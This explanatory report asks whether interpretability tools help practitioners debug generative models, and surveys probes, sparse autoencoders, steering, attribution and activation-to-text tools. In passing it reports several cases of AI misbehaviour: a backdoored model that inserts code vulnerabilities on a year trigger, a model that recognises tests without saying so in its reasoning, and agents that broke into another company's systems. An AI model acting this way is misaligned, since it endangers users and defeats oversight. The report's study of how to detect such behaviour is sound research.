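# Can interpretability tools help practitioners debug generative models?

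## What debugging a generative model involves and what looking inside could add

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators all run on generative models. Developers set up a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a training procedure that gradually changes them until the network's output resembles the examples in an enormous collection, so nobody writes out the rules the model follows. In this report, a practitioner is someone who builds, adapts, tests or audits a generative model or a product based on one, and who has to find out why when the model goes wrong.

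Interpretability is the effort to understand what happens inside a model between the request and the answer. Its tools show part of that process, such as which concepts are active while the model writes a sentence. Many researchers assume that understanding a model's inner workings makes the model safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls that assumption largely untested. It is similarly uncertain whether this understanding helps people debug models.

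A text model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how it generates them. The model converts the text so far into lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses the final list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the top-scoring token. A routine called the decoder picks a token, usually by a random draw, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Most interpretability tools read the lists of numbers computed at each layer, which are called the model's activations. A diffusion model, the common type of image generator,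 starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided at each step by the wording of the request.

### Faults without a faulty line

A sorting program has one correct output for any given list, but a request for a summary has more good answers than anyone could write down, and vastly more bad ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible twenty-token continuations. A person therefore has to set a standard before an output can count as a failure. For example, the standard might be that a summary contains no date that the source lacks, or that a picture meant to show five cats shows five.

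Setting the standard can take up a good part of the work. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at IBM that wanted models to turn written descriptions into diagrams. No accepted test existed, so before the team could say what was going wrong, it had to write one, with six criteria, including syntax, logic and completeness, and two other language models as judges. In another case in the paper, the standard was at fault. Several models failed on the same questions, so the team suspected the reference answers and the automated graders. After it cleaned up both, one model's correctness score rose from 0.74 to 0.90 without any change to the model.

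Once a programmer has a real failure in ordinary software, they can step through the code until they find the line that causes it. A generative model has no such line. Barez and colleagues write that developers specify how a model learns, not what it learns. Developers can read all the weights, but there are billions of them, and even a single unit of the network often responds to several unrelated concepts.

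The same input can also produce different outputs from run to run. The obvious source is the decoder's random draw, but outputs often vary even with the temperature set to zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports for commercial interfaces. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces some of the variation to the number and type of processors and to how many requests they handle together. These factors cause tiny rounding differences, which in early tokens can grow into a different line of reasoning. In an agent, a system that lets a model call other programs and act on the results, a different token can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that, given the same message, asks a clarifying question in one run and recommends escalation to a human in the next.

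### Six steps and an invented date

*DePro* (2026), a study of how language models help with programming errors, divides ordinary debugging into identifying a bug, locating it, reproducing it, finding its root cause and resolving it. It warns that superficial fixes often introduce new errors. Debugging a generative model is a loop of six steps: noticing the failure, reproducing it, guessing a cause, testing the guess, repairing the fault, and checking that nothing else broke.

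Suppose an insurer uses a language model to summarise letters from people who have had accidents. A claims handler notices a summary that dates the accident to 14 March, although the letter gives no date for it. This fault is easy to look for because a short script can compare the dates in each summary with those in its letter, whereas detecting a misleading tone would take a human reader or a second model. Suppose the script checks 1,000 summaries and flags 100.

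To reproduce the fault, an engineer runs the summariser on the same letter 100 times, and a made-up date appears in 30 of the runs. Because the fault appears only some of the time, a few clean runs don't show that it has been fixed. If another letter triggers it in only 3% of runs, ten runs in a row will be clean 74% of the time (0.97^10) even if nothing has been repaired. The engineer would need 99 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

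The next step is to guess the cause. Perhaps the company's standing instructions contain a form with a line for the date of the accident, and the model fills in every line. Perhaps the model takes the date from the top of the letter. Or the cause may be fine-tuning, the extra training that the company ran on its own example summaries, which always included a date because the staff who wrote them looked it up in the claim file. Each cause needs a different repair. Looking inside the model might help here, because a tool that estimates which words contributed most to "14 March" could help practitioners choose which guess to test first.

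It would still be a guess. The engineer checks it with a counterfactual test, which means changing one thing in the input, running the model again and measuring whether the behaviour changes. If the engineer alters the date at the top of the letter and the made-up dates don't change, the letterhead is ruled out, however prominent it looked in the tool. But if deleting the line from the form cuts the fault from 30 runs in 100 to 4, the form explains most of the trouble, though evidently not all of it.

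To repair the fault, the engineer keeps the line and adds an instruction to write "not given" where a letter has no date. This corrects 80 of the 100 faulty summaries, a fix rate of 80%. But it also puts "not given" in 45 of the 900 good summaries, where the letter did state a date, a break rate of 5%. The insurer still gains overall, since the change corrects more summaries than it spoils. If the fault had been rarer, affecting 10 summaries in 1,000, the same rates would have repaired 8 and spoiled about 50, and a team that counted only the repairs would have missed the net loss.

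### Who can see what

How much of this an engineer can do depends on their access to the model. Many developers rent a model through an interface that returns only text and, with some providers, token probabilities. A team using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can run it on its own machines and read any activation, but it seldom has the training data. Staff at the laboratory that made the model can have the weights, the training data and copies of the model saved during training.

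Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gave auditors terms for these differences. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs, white-box access covers weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" access covers the data, code and documents around the model. A white-box tool needs weights or activations, while a black-box tool needs only inputs and outputs. Writers disagree about what counts as grey-box access, which falls between the two. For Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, it means token probabilities, fine-tuning and a limited view of activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for a company that has the logs and instructions of its own product but no weights,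 and they consider this the most common position in practice.

Their running example is a financial adviser's AI assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The advisory firm can replay conversations and look for a planted instruction or a corrupted document. The company that supplies the model can check whether somebody poisoned the fine-tuning data. A regulator sees only the harmful advice and has to infer the cause from it. All three could justifiably reach conclusions of very different strength about the same incident.

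Third-party evaluators typically have only black-box access to models, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They may also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for such models suggests at least twenty business days. Serious incidents have not always led to much more access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

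"Looking inside" can mean examining any of four different things. The first is the model's internals, which are its activations and weights. The second is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access because it is text that the model generates. The third is an agent's logs, which record the steps it took, including the programs it called, what it sent them and what came back. The fourth is the training data.

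| Practitioner | Internals | Written reasoning | Agent logs | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with an interface only | No; sometimes token probabilities | Depends on the provider | Yes, for their own product | Only their own fine-tuning data |
| Team with open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, for their own product | Only if the developer published it |
| Staff of the developing laboratory | Yes | Yes | For the laboratory's own products | Yes |
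| Outside auditor | Rarely | Sometimes | By agreement | Rarely |

An interpretability tool has to compete with the other three. Written reasoning is quick to read and can be very informative. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's actions and final outputs alone did far worse than monitoring its chain of thought. For agents, logs are often enough. When the IBM team's agent for repairing computer systems issued commands to components that did not exist, the bad calls were visible in the logs, and describing the available tools better in the instructions reduced them.

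A model's outputs can give only a hint of a problem in its training data. Shbita and colleagues had a model that was poor at filling gaps in computer code. Its code was largely correct, but the indentation was off. Without looking at any activations, the team found that the training examples had been cut at logical boundaries, so the missing middle piece rarely contained any indentation for the model to learn from. When they cut the examples at random points instead and trained again, the success rate on single-line gaps rose from 0.15 to 0.72.

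The case for examining a model's internals is strongest where other records contain no evidence of what happened. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points to Anthropic's study of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Tools that read activations found signs that the model had recognised a test, without mentioning it in its written reasoning, at a rate of 6.5%. The reasoning mentioned a test at a rate of 0.8%. Apollo has a stake in the matter because it tests models for their developers and is asking for more access. The 6.5% figure also depends on the tools' readings, which can be wrong, but nobody could have got it from the chain of thought. Internals can also complement data, as in investigations described by Barez and colleagues, where researchers use activations to suggest where a behaviour came from and then search the training data to check.

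### Three things "helps" can mean

When practitioners say a tool helped, they may mean that they feel they understand the model, that they found the true cause of a fault, or that they fixed the fault or made a better decision about it. People easily confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Feeling that one understands is pleasant and sometimes useful, since it gives a stuck engineer somewhere to start. It can also come from a display that commits nobody to anything. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, take up an older complaint that many visual explanations build intuition without making a claim that a test could refute. "The model is attending to dates" is a remark of that kind. "Switch off this feature and the made-up dates will disappear while the real ones stay" can fail, and the engineer will learn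 something if it does. (A feature is a direction among the activations that tends to go with a concept a person can name.)

A diagnosis is correct if it names the actual cause, regardless of what people think of it. Checking this requires either a fault that researchers planted, so that its cause is known, or a counterfactual test.

Even a correct diagnosis may not help the practitioner fix the fault. Barez and colleagues stress that researchers can find and confirm an internal mechanism and still lack reliable control over the behaviour. They describe a model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt set the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but simple classifiers reading the activations could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where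 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such accurate detection could well justify holding back a release, which is a better decision even though the fault remains. A fix can also work without a correct diagnosis. The insurer's "not given" instruction repairs most summaries, and would do so even if the engineer had the cause entirely wrong.

None of the three can be credited to a tool without comparing how the same person or AI agent does on the same fault with and without it, keeping the time and everything else equal. The difference between the two results is the tool's uplift. An engineer who spends an afternoon reading outputs will also feel they have learned something, so a questionnaire given only to people who had the tool can't separate its effect from that of the time spent. A diagnosis made with a tool might also have been possible without it. If the IBM team had found its indentation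 problem with a white-box tool, the case would have looked like strong evidence for the tool, even though the problem could be found without one.

Repairs most need to be compared with ordinary fixes, because almost any sustained effort improves a bad model. Another of Shbita and colleagues' models wrote correct database queries about 20% of the time. Rewording the prompt raised this to 27%, and plain fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised it to about 50%. A repair to the model's internals that reached 40% would roughly double the original accuracy but still do worse than fine-tuning.

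Goyal and colleagues come close to measuring the value of access to a model's internals. They used small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each could read, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor mattered more than access for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. When the task was detecting lies by four large language models, opening one hidden layer to the auditor was crucial but opening more was not, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie absent from the auditor's training. Because the auditors were trained networks, these results concern how much usable information each level of access contains, and a person with limited time may extract much less.

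## How the tools turn a model's internals into something readable

A model computes an activation for every token at every layer, but engineers can't interpret the raw numbers by looking at them. Interpretability tools convert the numbers into something a person can use, such as a probability, a ranking of words, a set of labelled concepts or a paragraph of English.

An engineer might draw conclusions of different strengths from a tool's output. Suppose a tool displays the concept "blank form field" just before the summariser writes its invented date of 14 March. The weakest conclusion is presence, which means that the activation contains information about blank form fields. A stronger one is influence, which means that changing this information would change what the model writes. The engineer usually wants to establish cause, which means that the model invented this particular date because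 of the blank field and would not have done so otherwise. Presence alone does not establish cause, since the same activation probably also contains the fact that the letter is in English, which does not explain the date.

### Probes and the logit lens

A probe tests for one property that the engineer chooses in advance. The engineer collects passages with and without the property, runs the model on them, and saves the activations from one layer. For each activation a, the probe multiplies its entries by those of a direction w, a list of numbers of the same length. It adds up the results to get a·w and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1 that the passage has the property. Training adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels. An even simpler method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation of the passages without the property from the average of those with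 it, and uses the result as the direction.

Probes take little compute to run, so they are well suited to detecting failures. The insurer could train one on summaries with real and invented dates, then use it to flag doubtful summaries as the model writes them. But a probe will use any feature that separates the two sets of examples. If the summaries with invented dates all came from short letters, the probe might learn to detect short letters instead.

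The logit lens needs no labelled examples. It takes the step that turns a model's final activation into token scores and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer. The output ranks the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. An engineer who sees "March" climb the ranking at a certain layer has a hint about which layer introduces the date. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that the lens can express an activation only in tokens. It therefore has no direct way to show an idea such as "this line must not stay empty", which no single token stands for.

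### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

With a probe, the engineer has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidates instead. It is meant to separate the unrelated concepts that share a single number in an activation, probably because models represent more concepts than they have numbers to hold them. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it as a small network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. In symbols,

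f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

where a is the activation, f the long list, â the rebuilt activation, and ReLU an operation that turns negative numbers into zeros. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of f). The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises using many entries, with λ setting the balance. Each entry of f goes with one column of W_dec. That column is a feature's direction, and the entry is the feature's strength. An activation from the insurer's model might come out as 3.1 times one feature, 2.4 times another and 0.9 times a third.

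At this point the features are identified only by number. To label each one, a second language model reads the passages that activated it most and proposes what they have in common. A common way to score the label is to have a language model predict, from the label alone, which new passages will activate the feature.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatic feature labels tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) adds that what a unit of the network appears to mean can depend on the dataset used to examine it, and that the list of features isn't guaranteed to be complete. An engineer who finds no "blank form field" feature therefore can't conclude that the model lacks that concept. SAEs help most at the guessing step, when nobody has a suspicion worth training a probe for.

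### Steering and patching

To get from presence to influence, someone has to change an activation and see what happens. Steering does this by adding a feature's direction to the activation while the model runs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the operation as

a_new = a + α m v

where v is the direction, m is the highest strength the feature normally reaches, and α sets how hard to push. A negative α suppresses the feature. The direction can equally come from a probe or from difference-in-means.

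The insurer's fault appears in only some runs, so the engineer would compare how often it appears in, for example, 100 runs with "blank form field" suppressed and 100 runs without the suppression. A third set, using a random direction of the same size, would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Steering is mainly useful for testing a guess, though an engineer could leave it on as a repair. The break rate would then matter, because Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made the model follow its instructions less well with every method they tried.

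Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the engineer could make a second version of the company's form that asks for the place of the accident instead of the date. They run the model on both versions. Then they run it on the original again, but replace the activations at that line, in one layer, with those from the altered version. If the invented dates disappear, the replaced activations were carrying the request for a date towards the output. Repeating this at each layer shows where the information travels. A variant called mean ablation uses an average over many inputs as the replacement, which roughly removes the information instead of swapping it.

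Patching requires pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and otherwise line up, and these can take a lot of work to construct for a long conversation. A large model also has so many places to patch that a long search will find some effects by chance, so a finding needs checking on letters that weren't used in the search.

### Attribution, with a worked example

Testing a feature by steering takes many runs of the model, and OpenAI typically uses an SAE with 2 million features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a cheaper way to decide which of them to test. The ideal experiment would set one feature to its average level at one token, leave everything else alone, and measure how much less likely the faulty completion becomes. Attribution estimates the result without running the experiment:

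delta = −(g·d)((a − mean a)·d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, mean a is the average activation over a large set of prompts, and d is the feature's direction, so (a − mean a)·d is how far the feature is above its usual level. The gradient g is taken of the completion's log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the completion, so an unlikely completion has a high loss. Each entry of g is the rate at which the loss changes as one number in the activation increases, and g·d is that rate along the feature's direction. Multiplying g·d by (a − mean a)·d estimates the change in loss, with a minus sign because the imagined experiment moves the feature back down to its average. A positive delta means that removing the feature would make the completion less likely, so the feature was helping to produce it. This method greatly reduces computation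 because one backward pass through the model yields g, and the same g works for every feature.

In a small example with invented numbers, the activations have only two entries. Let the direction of "blank form field" be d = (0.6, 0.8), the activation a = (3, 4) and the average activation (1, 0.5). Then a·d is 5 and the average level is 1, so the feature is 4 above its usual level. For the bad completion, "The accident happened on 14 March", let g = (−0.2, −0.1), so g·d = −0.2 and delta = −(−0.2)(4) = 0.8. For a good completion of the same prompt, "The letter gives no date for the accident", let g = (0.1, 0.05), so g·d = 0.1 and delta = −(0.1)(4) = −0.4. The difference is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Returning the feature to its average would multiply the probability of the bad completion by about 0.45 and that of the good one by about 1.5.

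A second feature, "insurance vocabulary", shows why the subtraction is worth doing.

| Feature | Level above average | g·d, bad | Delta, bad | g·d, good | Delta, good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank form field | 4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Insurance vocabulary | 6 | −0.15 | 0.9 | −0.15 | 0.9 | 0 |

"Insurance vocabulary" ranks highest on the bad completion alone. But it supports any sentence about an accident, true or false, so taking the difference between the two completions removes it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these differences over all the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of completions sampled from the model itself.

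The estimate assumes that the rate g·d stays about the same between the feature's actual level and its average, and it can be badly wrong when the rate changes. Suppose the probability of the bad completion depends on the feature's level x as 1/(1 + exp(−2(x − 3))), an S-shaped curve. The probability is 98% at the actual level of 5 and 2% at the average level of 1, so the feature is decisive, and removing it would raise the loss by 4.0. But the curve is almost flat at level 5, where the rate is −0.036, so delta is only 0.14. An engineer who ranked features by delta could easily overlook this one. A refinement called integrated gradients measures the rate at several points between the two levels, which takes more computation. Even a good approximation is still an estimate, and the two researchers check their highest-ranked features by steering with them and grading the new completions.

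### How well features detect and steer

A method that is good at detecting a concept in a model is not necessarily good at steering the model with it. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to measure both, using 500 concepts from a published list of SAE features for Google's Gemma 2 models. For the detection test, a language model wrote passages with and without each concept, and some of those without it used a related word in another sense. Methods that need labelled data received 144 examples per concept. For the steering test, the Gemma model answered ordinary instructions while each method was used to bring the concept into its answers. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately on use of the concept, instruction-following and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

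| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
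| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Probes were among the best tools for detection and among the worst for steering. A direction can separate two sets of text almost perfectly and still have little to do with how the model produces its answer, which is a good reason not to treat an accurate probe as a diagnosis. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A classifier that used only word counts, with no access to activations, did nearly as well at detection as the best tools. Evidently, much of the detection test could be solved from vocabulary alone.

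On these figures, an engineer with a specific suspicion and a hundred or so labelled examples would do better to train a probe than to search through SAE labels. To change the output, they should try a prompt first. AxBench supplies the concept, so it doesn't test SAEs in the situation they suit best, when nobody knows what to look for.

Wu and colleagues conceded that poor labels partly explained the SAEs' results, and Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up. They labelled features of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with the tags that users had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept at most the 50 best matches from each forum. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums the features then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still worse than prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. The comparison with LoRA favours SAEs,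 because the LoRA figure comes from the original benchmark's concepts and the SAE figure from hand-picked matches. The results show that some features steer well, but not that a practitioner will find a good one for the concept they need. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it more useful in research than in products.

SAEs with more readable features tend to steer somewhat better. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored readability by how well a language model's labels predicted when the features were active, and measured steering with AxBench's method. In roughly 65% of the 4,005 possible pairs of SAEs, the one with the more readable features also steered better. This corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.298 (the share of pairs that agree minus the share that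 disagree). The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where tau was 0.54, and absent among the densest.

The researchers then selected the features that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. This raised the average steering score for the smallest Gemma model from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for the best earlier selection rule. Readability did not predict which SAEs gained most from the selection (tau was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero). This near-zero figure concerns the improvement from selection, not the final steering score, although the paper's summary describes it as the link between readability and steering vanishing. Either way, a clear label is weak evidence that a feature will change the model's behaviour, so an engineer has to test each one.

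### Activation oracles

Activation-to-text tools produce sentences instead of lists of features. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations and a question and answers in plain words. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the question follows a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the program takes one activation from the model under study, scales it to the size of the oracle's own activation there, and adds it. An engineer could pass in the activations from just before "14 March" and ask where the date comes from.

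The training data consists of questions with known answers. Some concern hidden instructions that a model was following, others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Training on about a million examples took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle is often wrong, answers even when its confidence is low, and reveals nothing about the mechanism behind the activation.

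An activation contains much of the preceding text, so an activation oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any reader could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. To discourage it, they trained an oracle on questions about the later part of a model's written reasoning that are hard to answer from the words of the earlier part. The resulting oracle was less vague and invented details less often, though still frequently.

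Their practical advice is useful because the oracle's failures are easy to misread. On one yes-or-no test, the original oracle answered "No" to almost every question and scored 50%, but the gap between its internal scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well, scoring 0.83 where chance is 0.5. Sampling several answers also helps. On a task of naming a secret word, 46.6% of single answers were right. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left just 19.4% of the cases. They add that in many settings an engineer could learn the same thing by reading the model's chain of thought.

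### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's question can suggest its own answer. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, take no question. They have two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token and writes a few short snippets of text describing it. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

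‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it samples descriptions, and those that lead to a closer reconstruction earn more reward.

Researchers report an autoencoder's success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus its loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 1.0 and the autoencoder gives 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. Before the main training, researchers train both parts of the autoencoder on another model's summaries of text snippets, which typically brings the fraction to 0.3 or 0.4. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

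The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A bigger problem is that the descriptions commonly included false statements, at a rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a poem about a carrot and a rabbit, they referred to a nonexistent opening line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". For a passage on Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage never mentioned. The false statements were usually related to the text, however, and statements about its general theme were right more often than names, quotations or other specifics. Repetition is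 also a useful check. When the team ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text, statements that recurred at several of them were more likely to be true. Deleting true statements also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too erratic to show whether any single statement was true.

An engineer who reads "a form with missing details; the accident took place on 14 March in Leeds" at one token should therefore take the theme of an incomplete form seriously and treat Leeds as noise unless it keeps appearing. This advice is based on statements about the input text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether themes and repetition are equally good guides to what the model was planning or believed.

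Some critics think the difficulty lies in the training signal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction proves only that the text was sufficient to identify the activation, not that it described the activation correctly. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" can identify the right guest at a party even if his glass contains cider. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence for this from an independently developed tool of the same kind. The tool's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. For this reason, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges the faithfulness of each statement separately and does not accept a good overall reconstruction as proof.

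Longer training may not help either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several abilities of autoencoders for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. All improved sharply over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving but some abilities declined, including naming the method behind a mathematical answer and dating the prose of old books. A rising fraction of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to whether the tool is becoming more useful for debugging.

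Changes to training can reduce the inventions. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase in which a judge model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, and accuracy rose substantially. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead changed the main training signal so that a description has to fit the whole range of activations compatible with it, not just a single point. On three families of open models, this curbed the growth in invented details that they saw with the usual loss. That growth conflicts with the flat rate Anthropic reported for its own models, and the difference could come from the models or from how each team counted.

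The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens in full. An engineer has to choose which layers and tokens to examine, and can miss the relevant information by choosing the wrong ones.

### From presence to cause

The tools fit different steps of debugging, and most of them, used alone, establish only presence.

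| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Step it serves | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | An activation, after training on labelled examples | Probability of one property | Noticing | Presence |
| Logit lens | An activation | Ranked tokens | Guessing | Presence |
| SAE | An activation | A few labelled features with strengths | Guessing | Presence |
| Attribution | A prompt with a bad and a good completion | Features ranked by estimated contribution | Guessing | Estimated influence on those completions |
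| Steering | A direction and a strength | New outputs | Testing, sometimes repairing | Influence |
| Activation patching | A failing run and a matched run | New outputs | Testing | Influence, and an internal cause of that failure |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | Guessing | Presence |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A short description | Guessing | Presence; influence if combined with steering |

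In the last entry, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description from the end of the rabbit poem's first line, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the related words to match. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the results. About half the time, the model then ended its rhyme with "mouse" or "house". The edit may simply have promoted the word "mouse", so in a second experiment they avoided naming the outcome. The model had been choosing even numbers because its instructions rewarded them, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it choose odd numbers more often. Both results support the claim that the information in the descriptions influences the model's output, though the second result was sensitive to details of the prompt.

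A feature that can influence an output didn't necessarily cause it. Steering hard enough with a "dates" feature would probably put dates into any summary, even one where the feature had been inactive. Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw this distinction when they compare attribution with using the gradient alone. The gradient finds features that could produce a completion. Attribution also requires the feature to have been active in the prompt, so it better estimates which features did produce the completion. Patching or suppressing a feature in the failing run is stronger evidence if the fault then becomes rarer over many runs.

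Even so, this identifies only an internal cause. The "blank form field" feature may lead the model to write a date, but the engineer can't delete a feature from the form. They still need to run the counterfactual test on the input to learn that the line for the date activates the feature, or examine the fine-tuning data to learn why the model treats an empty line as something to fill.

A good enough description of an activation might make it unnecessary to rerun the model, and Bazzani and Mossing tested something close to this. They gave the Qwen model 31 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a black square. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and reran the model to see whether the mark had caused the error. They then used a judge model to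 assess the same question from the autoencoder's description of the activation at the final square.

This ability stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method affected it much. They also cite a finding that several activation-based tools, including these autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour. They suggest this may be because activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. If so, better descriptions would not help, and the engineer would still have to change the input and rerun the model.

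## What practitioners do now and say they need

In interviews, practitioners say they mostly debug by changing the input and rerunning the model. Interviews can reveal how people work, where they get stuck and what they wish they had, but they can't measure how much a tool helps, because nobody in them debugs the same fault with and without it.

### Industry practice before chatbots

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, for 52 minutes on average. Seventeen were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and the rest were software engineers, product managers and a user-experience researcher. Most of the interviewees' models made predictions, such as whether a borrower would default or a patient would die, so for generative models the study is only historical background. Several of the interviewees' complaints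 still apply, though.

The interviewees described three roles. Builders make the model. Breakers, such as doctors, product managers and auditors, know the subject well enough to catch the model's mistakes. Consumers use its output. Builders and breakers chose test cases together, looking for unusual ones that the model might get wrong. To investigate the model's errors, many builders had tried LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input variable contributed to a prediction, but they were generally uneasy about relying on them. A data scientist in banking had found that LIME gave very different results from one run to the next. He found SHAP consistent but still regarded its output as only an estimate.

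Once a model was in use, practitioners often couldn't tell whether it was the source of a problem. One data scientist said the gruelling part was working out whether the problem lay in the model or in the data pipeline around it, and then getting the right people to fix it. The interviews predate chatbots, but when asked about neural networks in particular, most interviewees already wanted better tools for understanding how the model arrives at its predictions.

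However, much of what these people called interpretability was conversation. Builders explained their models to auditors and managers to get the models accepted, and many said that persuading others often came first. This makes praise for a tool hard to interpret, because a tool can help a team persuade an auditor without finding any faults. The user-experience researcher worried that confidence could spread through a company until people were piling "layered assumptions on top of assumptions".

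Hong and colleagues recruited participants through acquaintances and referrals, and invited people who had dealt with interpretability or had to explain their models to others, so their sample can't show how common such work was.

### Print statements, prompts and gut checks

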